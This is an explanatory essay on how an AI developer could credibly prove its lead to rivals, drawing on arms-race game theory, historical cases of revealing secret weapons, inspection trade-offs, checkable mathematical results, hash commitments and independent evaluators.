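Paarporn and Brown's model doesn't include leakage, but it is easy to add. Suppose B learns from A's demonstration that A is strong, and also learns enough to cut its own costs from 0.5 to 0.4. B then invests 1.22. It would have invested 0.92 if A had kept quiet, and nothing if it had learned only that A was strong. A fairly small leak therefore makes the demonstration intensify a contest it should have ended. The model has no measure of safety, so we can't use it to judge whether the fiercer contest would be more dangerous.

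Arms races offer examples of both responses. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the United States reacted in the late 1950s, when it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had only 4, and by 1965 the Americans had built more than 1,000. Khrushchev was bluffing, but the United States was rich, and believing him did not discourage it. As an example of the opposite response, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but have not tried to catch up with the nuclear powers. Fear of retaliation may explain this as well as the size of the gap does.

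### When a laggard might attack

A company that loses hope of catching up can leave the market, but a state that expects its rival to gain overwhelming military power can't escape the threat by quitting the race, and may try to stop the rival's project by force. Suppose B's government puts its loss at 100 if it falls permanently into A's power, and at 40 if it ends A's project with a limited attack. If it thinks it has a 70% chance of catching up in time, its expected loss from racing is 30, so it races. If A then tries to make B give up by proving that B's chance is only 20%, the expected loss from racing rises to 80, and B would rather attack.

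*The Manhattan Trap* gives three conditions, any one of which might allow a state to develop superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't realize what superintelligence would mean, it can hide its progress, or its rivals think they can still win. Proof of a commanding lead would tend to remove all three. The paper adds that rivals may keep pace by stealing the leader's research, and may attack if they can't steal it. On this view, leaks have a benefit because they make the leader less threatening to its rivals.

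There are several reasons to doubt that a proven lead would cause a war:

- The argument requires superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* adopts this assumption from advocates of racing and doesn't defend it. If AI improves gradually, other states may be able to keep up militarily, and a nine-month lead in coding would be no reason to bomb anybody.
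- An attacker risks retaliation. It would have to believe both that it could destroy enough of the leader's data centres and chip factories to matter, and that the war would stay limited.
- A rival state may know about the lead already. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a project of this size would be very hard to hide, since other states could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. In that case proof adds little to their fear.

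How close the leader is to a dangerous capability may matter more than how far ahead it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a state completes a weapon predicts preventive war better than whether the state has a weapons programme. A leader could perhaps prove that it is a year ahead of B in mathematics without suggesting that it is a year away from superintelligence, but a nervous government might draw that conclusion anyway.

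The possibility of attack could also restrain the leader. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang outlined in 2025 how threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. If that worked, the state that had proved its lead would be the one that raced less.

### What players do in simulated races

Nobody has yet observed a race to superintelligence, but people have often simulated one in games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the front-runner from developing radically transformative AI, sometimes after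 learning of the front-runner's progress from published research. When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and teams often broke these agreements.

These results count against the idea that laggards give up, but they are weak evidence about how proof of a lead affects rivals. Players in the game can learn from public research how to make progress as well as who is ahead, so the races may be due to leaked know-how rather than knowledge of the lead. In favour of openness, Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up armed forces could be less destabilizing than building up cyber weapons. They suggested that this might be because players can see armies growing but can build cyber weapons in secret.

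The method has serious limits too, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the four researchers ran the games, and they say that facilitators who also helped design the game may have steered its stories. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions and don't report how many sessions ended in an attack. Many players worked on AI risk or were training to, and they may have acted out the dangers they already worried about. *The Manhattan Trap* cites the same games to support its argument, so the two sources are not independent.

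After years of watching these games, the facilitators came to see an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. The earlier arithmetic suggests why. If A could guarantee B's independence, B's loss from losing the race might be 30 instead of 100. With a 20% chance of success, B's expected loss from racing would then be only 24, less than the 40 it would lose by attacking. B could therefore accept A's lead, provided that it believed the guarantee.

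## How states have revealed or hidden secret weapons

Armed forces have long had to decide whether to show their rivals what they can do. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but it deters nobody because the Soviets haven't yet told anyone about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once the enemy knows about them. For example, a way of hacking into missiles before launch may fail once the enemy learns of it, because the enemy can repair the weakness it relies on, whereas a tank would still work.

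### When a secret is worth giving up

A state that hides such a capability gets no deterrence from it. If the state only announces the capability, its rival may suspect a bluff, as an American general does in the film. A demonstration is more convincing, but it may show the rival how to defend itself, which would make the weapon useless both in war and as a deterrent.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that in long peacetime rivalries, a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace that capability, and if it doubts that its rival can counter it.

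A simple example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a war would cost state A 300, or 200 if A can use its secret weapon, and there is a 20% chance that state B will start one. If A hides the weapon, its expected loss is 40. If A demonstrates the weapon and B can't counter it, the chance of war falls to 10% and A's expected loss to 20. If B does find a countermeasure, the chance of war returns to 20% and A has to fight without the weapon, so its expected loss is 60. Where q is the chance that B finds a countermeasure,

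A's expected loss after a demonstration = 20(1 − q) + 60q = 20 + 40q

A should therefore reveal the weapon only if q is below 50%. But if A has a second, equally good secret weapon, a countermeasure to the first only returns A's expected loss to 40, so A risks nothing by revealing the first.

Green and Long's cases from the 1980s fit this pattern. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses easily, and the Americans kept the programme secret. In 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how a Korean airliner had been shot down. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces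 were slow to change and would have found new procedures and encryption expensive.

The main case in the 2020 article is the hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking them and hid this ability, fearing that the Soviets would build quieter ones. A spy ring eventually revealed the ability to the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of it. The United States was more open about its intentions. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to expect American forces to hunt the submarines.

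These cases illustrate the theory better than they test it, because historians can't study capabilities that states still hide, and the evidence for Canopy Wing comes from a hostile intelligence service.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state doesn't have to choose between revealing and concealing. It can show that its missiles hit ships at a certain range while keeping the technical details secret. But this works only if the effect doesn't give away the method. Holmes also warns that appearances can mislead. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles on deck, while superior American ships kept theirs inside the hull.

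### The atomic bomb

Knowing about the atomic bomb could help a rival build one, but it did not help anyone defend against it. The United States proved that the bomb worked by destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Within days of the first attack, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history written to draw lessons for AI, explains that the report revealed the scale of the project and hinted at which methods might work. Soviet engineers used it as a textbook and a list of problems to solve. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had left out the most advanced technical secrets, which he thought were the ones that mattered. His critics thought that even a general outline would save the Soviets time, and the historian Michael Gordin judges that they were more right than wrong.

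Groves didn't know that Soviet spies had already passed on much of what he was withholding. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until it starts a chain reaction. Having two sources reassured Soviet scientists, who expected to be executed if the first test failed, that the design was not an American trick. The design also helped the Soviets get round the Western allies' control of the best uranium ore, because their own poor ore was good enough for making plutonium. They copied the design for their first test, in 1949.

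It is hard to say how much of this leaked through the demonstration itself. Soviet spies had been at work before Hiroshima, so the Soviets already knew that the Americans were serious about the bomb. In August 1945 they learned that the method worked. Stalin chose to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. According to the history, spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but the Soviets could have built one within a few years without it. The public report and the stolen papers filled gaps in each other, so nobody can neatly divide the time saved between them.

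### Soviet missiles and American stealth aircraft

The Soviet Union showed much less of its long-range missile force. Launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 proved that it had a powerful rocket, but not that it had many missiles. It kept the number of missiles secret, which made Khrushchev's boasts, mentioned earlier, easier to believe.

The Naval Submarine League credits Sputnik, the imaginary "missile gap" and Khrushchev's statements with speeding up the Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Polaris programmes. The United States had already begun those programmes because of the hydrogen bomb, so Khrushchev's bluff didn't cause the whole build-up. The Americans mistakenly inferred a large force from one impressive launch. Observers could make the same mistake about an AI developer that publishes one impressive result, because a single result doesn't show how often the model succeeds or what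 each success costs.

In August 1980 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the country could build aircraft that existing air defences could not reliably detect. The claim was true, but Brown did not explain the technology, and the Air Force did not acknowledge its F-117 stealth aircraft until 1988.

Green and Long describe how the United States then tried to mislead the Soviets about how stealth worked. French intelligence had obtained a file showing which Western technologies Soviet spies were looking for. A CIA official who helped run the deception says the Pentagon planted false information about stealth. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat, and perhaps to focus their research on it, but found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it.

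The deception may have helped, but stealth may simply have been hard to counter. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* identifies another possible benefit, that a rival may waste money on defences against a weapon it only partly understands. Planting false technical details would be risky for an AI leader that wants to bargain, since a rival that discovered them might stop believing the leader's true claims as well.

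### Which AI capabilities perish when shown

Cyber weapons are especially easy to ruin by revealing them, because a target that sees exactly how an attack works knows what to repair. Anthropic faced this problem when it announced its Mythos model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but they withheld the details of most because over 99% remained unrepaired. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hash commitments, which are short codes computed from hidden files. Once a file is released, outsiders can use its code to check that nobody has changed it.

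Unlike a state that meant to use the flaws, Anthropic wanted them repaired, but the repairs are slow. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of repairs to 629, about 12%. Users may not have installed those repairs.

The ability to find flaws stays useful longer than any particular flaw. One of Anthropic's tests used Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since repaired in a newer version. Mythos turned them into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, did so only twice in several hundred attempts. A leader can therefore demonstrate its skill on flaws that are no longer useful and keep the useful ones secret. The skill may also lose value if rivals use similar models to fix flaws in their own software, but that will take much longer than repairing one flaw.

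Hiding the method doesn't always prevent countermeasures. Around the start of December 2026, the US National Security Agency revealed that leading AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* quotes a British official who confirmed a "valid" discovery but gave no specifics. Gongora's *Digital security* reports that eight large technology companies urged everyone to upgrade as soon as possible. They could do so without explaining the attack because replacements designed to resist quantum computers already existed and protected 70% of British internet traffic. A state that boasted of breaking its rival's codes would probably prompt the rival to upgrade too, even if it kept the method secret.

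Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography, published on 30 November, were a safer demonstration. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes an IBM cryptographer who estimated that the main attack would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer. The papers are evidence of what Anthropic's model can do in mathematics, but they don't give anyone a usable weapon or make it necessary to replace working encryption.

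The table sorts some AI capabilities by how well they would survive being shown.

| What the leader shows | What a rival can do in response | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A particular software flaw | Repair it | Access to machines without the repair |
| A way to break a code in use | Change codes, often over years | Access to messages it has already recorded |
| Skill at finding flaws | Search its own software first | Most of the skill's value for some time |
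| Skill at proving theorems | Try to copy it | All of it, though the lead may shrink |
| Faster AI research | Try to copy it, or attack the project | All of it, unless an attack succeeds |

A rival cannot counter a theorem, so Green and Long's reasoning favours using mathematics to prove a lead in AI. But they worry mainly that a rival will counter a capability, while an AI leader must also worry that a rival will copy it. A demonstration that avoids one of these risks can still create the other.

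### Why states rarely let each other look

Instead of staging a demonstration, a leader could let its rival inspect its laboratories. States have often resisted inspections, even when they had much to gain from them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states keep paying for arms races, even when an agreement would leave both sides better off, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn enough to help their own side attack. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, since enough inspectors could catch any cheat.

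Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches a violation. It must be at least τ_min, or the inspected state will cheat, and at most τ_max, or the other side will learn so much that it prefers to break the deal and exploit what it knows. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max

Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating on a deal undetected and loses 20 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of being caught is at least 60%. Suppose also that attacking that state without inspections would leave its rival 20 worse off than keeping the peace, but that every 10 percentage points of detection improve the rival's result from attacking by 5. Above 40%, the rival would rather attack, so no level of inspection works. If the inspections revealed half as much useful information, the rival would prefer to attack only above 80%, and any chance of detection from 60% to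 80% would work. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is a striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein. To confirm that he had no weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but that office also ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

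Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. An AI developer whose lead is smaller than its rivals think has a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

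In the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once satellites could do the monitoring. A treaty on medium-range missiles needed inspectors, because these missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty, signed in 1987, allowed much narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile was of a banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

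Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused. Leaders may also cite security to cover other motives. In the 1980s, the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Still, the missile treaty is good evidence for the theory, because the two sides reached a deal after they found a less revealing way to inspect.

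### Whether AI monitoring could be kept narrow

*The Manhattan Trap* expects the trade-off to be mild for an agreement not to build superintelligence, since such a project would be hard to hide anyway. It recommends modest precautions, such as keeping the computers that train frontier models away from those that run military AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends building AI data centres apart from sensitive military sites. *The Manhattan Trap* is much less hopeful about agreements covering AI in general, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

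In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that even the monitoring of large training runs would stay narrow. To check a run's size, a monitor might want data on chips, their connections and network traffic, which would also reveal how the laboratory works and how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Better AI increases this risk, because a rival can store harmless-looking records and analyse them years later with a stronger model. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) writes that it is hard to prove what an AI monitoring tool does and doesn't collect, and that explaining how the tool works could expose the monitoring state's own secrets.

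Proving a lead is in one way easier than proving compliance, because Developer A can choose a single model to show and doesn't have to open every data centre to prove that nothing is hidden there. But if A also promises to pause, it has to prove that it isn't training anything in secret, which requires that broader monitoring.

Moving military computers elsewhere would also not protect A's algorithmic secrets, which are in the training run. A would need something like the missile sensor, or like the methods nuclear scientists have studied for confirming that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Inspectors could identify a missile by measuring it from outside, but measuring a data centre that way reveals only roughly how much computing power A has, not how capable its best model is.

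## Proof by results that are hard to produce and easy to check

Developer A can avoid inspections by showing what its model has produced while keeping the model hidden. This works best with problems that are much harder to solve than to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. The answer proves that somebody solved the problem but reveals almost nothing about how. The solver may have tried the first 23 prime numbers in turn until 83 worked, or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

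This protects A's methods, but it also means that developer B can't tell whether A was clever or just patient.

### What makes a solved problem convincing

B has good reason to be impressed by A's solution if the answer is quick to check, nobody had solved the problem before, A had a deadline, B knows how many attempts A made, and A has disclosed any human help.

Results in advanced mathematics used to be hard to check, because a long proof could take experts years to verify. Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from earlier ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

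A problem may also be listed as unsolved when it already has a solution. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

Deadlines matter because an answer given without one may have taken years of undisclosed work, and would then show little about what the model can do now.

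How impressive a result is can depend on how many attempts it took. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But Carlini and colleagues explain that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and that the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so $20,000 overstates the cost of finding this one flaw.

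A person who helps by suggesting the right approach may have done the hardest part. In the earlier example with three possible approaches, one hint saved B six months.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it published solutions or progress on roughly

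372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

The 372 results show little about the model's ability unless we also know that OpenAI gave it 4,000 problems. A much weaker model that succeeded on 1% of problems could also produce 372 results if OpenAI gave it 37,200 problems. The failures also add to the computing used per result. OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If that figure leaves out the failures, and each failure took as much computing as a success, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of thinking for every success.

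Even 9.3% isn't quite a success rate. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems. The company hasn't released the problems that the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks it should. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Success on problems a model picked for itself would be much less impressive.

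OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised 14 more. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code at first. That is about a third of the 372. In late November, Infobae put the share at about 42% of the main results. A suspicious rival could count only the computer-checked solutions and still conclude that the model had solved at least 127 of the 4,000 problems, or 3.2%. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the checked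 manuscripts first. That would also have been the better way to prove a lead, since doubters could cite the errors.

A more serious difficulty is that other models might have solved some of the same problems. Mowshowitz quotes a user who said that agents running released models from OpenAI and Anthropic had already solved some. Solutions to those problems would not be evidence that the internal model was ahead. OpenAI could show whether it was by running its best public model on all 4,000 problems and publishing both scores.

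### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In September, OpenAI had used the same internal model on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

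According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta that the computing cost several million dollars.

The company was fairly open about human help. Its staff set some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They moved agents from other problems when Navier–Stokes began to look promising. They also used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. These tasks didn't require much knowledge of fluids.

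Other mathematicians say OpenAI had more help than it admits. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using both companies' models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down under an outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge had been following, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Quanta, his statement also suggests that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to the pair's work.

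OpenAI denies this. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair published it, and nobody looked at specific users' data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this is unlikely. It also says the proofs differ significantly, and it credits Buckmaster and Alpöge with being first on their version of the Euler problem. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

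A Lean check can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't show where an idea came from. But even if Buckmaster is right, the agents went further than the work he thinks they drew on. At the time, he and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

The episode also shows how little information a rival may need. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September because of a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The rumour exaggerated what Buckmaster and Alpöge had done, but OpenAI had its proof four days later. However, the rumour sped up the proof of a theorem rather than the development of a model.

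On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with an unreleased version of Claude, and its Lean code ran to about 17 million lines. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its Prize* (2026), the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. They used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved the right statement, and separate programs to check the proof itself. They could do this in a day even though nobody fully understands the argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of it.

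The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge worked with the model for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches. He wrote, however, that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Anthropic had reported in August that an unreleased Claude failed in an earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis, but raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's relevant zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

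### What these results leave open

B wants to know whether A has a better model or just used more computing power. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. The October manuscripts are stronger evidence of a better model, because the average result took so little computing power. OpenAI also says its breakthroughs began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76, but outsiders can't check that.

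More detail would help, but OpenAI has reasons to withhold it. An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave the average computing power used, but not the prompts or the figure for each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says that people should treat claims that a single agent solved problems on the first try as unverified until others can use the model to replicate them. Giving others access to the model would settle the question, but it would also let rivals distil it.

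The results are also all in mathematics. Theorem proving is unusually easy to train a model for because a computer can check a proof, and a developer that leads in it may not lead in biology or in running a business. A lead in mathematics may not last long either. In the spring of 2026, Mowshowitz considered mathematics a relative weak point for Anthropic, but that November an Anthropic model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

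Most importantly, publishing a result shows that a company can produce it, but not that its rivals can't. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof for more than two weeks before they published it. In October, OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, but at first it kept the 1,147-page proof private. A rival could have many such proofs that it hasn't published. On 6 October, OpenAI published a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge published a proof of the full hypothesis 45 days later. An observer might conclude in October that OpenAI was ahead and in November that Anthropic was, without knowing what either company was keeping private at the time.

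The Yang–Mills case also shows how a checked proof can mislead. The physicists OpenAI put in charge of the proof eventually released the Lean code without the explanation. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes. It adds that other groups began using AI agents to work out an explanation within hours. Withholding the explanation therefore did little to protect the mathematics, though the model that found the proof stayed secret.

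### Dating a result without revealing it

Hash commitments, which Anthropic used for the software flaws that Mythos found, also let a developer prove when it had a result without publishing the result at the time. They work like this:

1. A puts the proof in a file and adds a long random number.
2. A runs the file through a public hash function, such as SHA-3, which turns a file of any size into a short code.
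3. A publishes the code where other people will record the date.
4. Later, A releases the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and see whether the code matches.

Changing a single letter in the file would produce a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the file from its code, or to make two files with the same code. The random number stops B from guessing the contents. If the file contained only a whole-number test score from 0% to 100%, B could compute the code for every possible score and see which one matched.

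Anthropic published its SHA-3 codes for the Mythos flaws on 7 April 2026. One 56-character code stands for a flaw in a program that separates the users of a shared cloud computer. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each code with a link to the hidden document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those affected.

The date is only as reliable as whoever recorded it. Anthropic's public list of flaws gives a "date committed" for each, but that date comes from the company's own records and may be earlier than the day the company computed or published the code. A rival should count from the day outsiders could first see the code.

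A code also proves nothing about a file's contents until A releases the file. A could publish codes for a hundred forecasts and later release only the forecasts that came true. To prevent this, A should number its codes and promise in advance to release every file.

Suppose A solves a problem in January and publishes a code for the file containing its solution. B solves the same problem in October and says so. A then releases the file, which proves that it was nine months ahead on that problem. A gives little away, since B already has its own solution, but it has proved only a lead that existed in January. This might still help A later by giving B reason to take A's next claim more seriously.

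### Problems chosen by somebody else

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which of these results to publish. A test is more convincing if somebody else chooses the problems and the developer has to answer quickly.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came close to this kind of proof. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six new problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access. But OpenAI ran the test itself. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* reports that the Olympiad's president said the organization couldn't validate how much computing the AI companies had used or whether humans had been involved. Google DeepMind then announced that its model had also solved five problems, so the test gave no evidence that OpenAI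 was ahead of Google.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a harder test called First Proof. They gave AI developers a week to answer ten research problems to which the mathematicians had unpublished solutions. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first thought its internal model had solved six, then reduced the number to five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that experts had to check whether the answers were correct. Lean proofs would have spared them much of that work.

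A and B could improve on these tests. Each could write 50 problems, or a neutral panel could write all 100, and they could publish a hash of the list so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. On the day of the test, a random draw would pick 20. To prevent cheating in the draw, A and B could each publish the hash of a secret number, then reveal both numbers and use their sum to select the problems. A would then have six hours to return proofs in Lean.

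Fixing the 20 problems beforehand makes it much harder for a weak model to look strong. If a model solves 20% of such problems, its developer could test it on 100 in private and publish only the 20 or so solutions. But if the model's results on each problem were independent, its chance of solving 12 or more of the 20 in the test would be only about 1 in 10,000. The time limit would also rule out six weeks of human steering like Alpöge's. To match the agent-hours of the Navier–Stokes effort within that limit, A would need almost 150,000 agents.

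B could privately run its own internal models on the same problems to see whether it was behind, and estimate the gap in months. Suppose that B's best models from nine, six and three months ago solve 2, 4 and 6 of the problems, its current model solves 8, and A's solves 14. If B kept gaining two problems every three months, it would need nine months to reach A's current score. If A also wanted to compare itself with B, both could submit hashes of their answers by the deadline and then reveal the answers together.

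Suitable problems would be hard to find. If B already knows the answers, A's success may show only that A can match B. If nobody knows them, some may be impossible to solve. First Proof avoided both difficulties by using mathematicians' unpublished work, but many mathematicians may now refuse to help. The panel that advised OpenAI has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers can't use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

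B might also choose problems whose answers would help it train a better model, so A should insist on subjects with little bearing on AI research. Twenty proofs would still give B some training data, but far less than access to the model would.

Even after a fair test, B wouldn't know how many computers A had used, or whether one model had produced all the answers. To find out, it would need an observer it trusted inside A, or cryptographic proofs about the model itself.

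## Outside evaluators who see the evidence and publish a verdict

Developer A can let an outside evaluator examine secrets it would never show developer B. The evaluator tests A's internal model, reads its records, talks to its staff and publishes a verdict. A can usually remove confidential details before the evaluator publishes, so B has to rely on the evaluator's judgment. For example, an evaluator could run OpenAI's unreleased model on the company's private test code and confirm the log-perplexity of 0.76 without publishing the code or the weights. It could also find out how many computers A used to solve a set of problems, and whether a single model produced all the answers.

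A short verdict leaks very little, but it is only as convincing as the evaluator. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A's claimed lead is real, and that the evaluator always confirms a real lead but also confirms a false one with probability f. After a favourable verdict, B should put the chance that the lead is real at

1 / (1 + f)

If f is 10%, the verdict leaves B 91% sure. But if B thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator would confirm anything A wanted, f rises to 55%, and the same verdict leaves B only 65% sure.

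### What an evaluator needs

Comparing two developers takes expertise, because a careless test can favour one of them. The evaluator has to notice if A trained its model on the test questions, and has to work as hard to get good answers from B's model as from A's. It also needs more access to A's work than B has, because an evaluator that could query only A's public model would learn little that B couldn't find out for itself.

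An evaluator's independence depends partly on money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR, the nonprofit behind the evaluations described below, relies mainly on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. METR's *Updates* records funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

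METR has also contradicted a developer in public. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had read too much into a survey of its own staff. B has more reason to believe an evaluator that agrees with A if that evaluator has sometimes disagreed with A.

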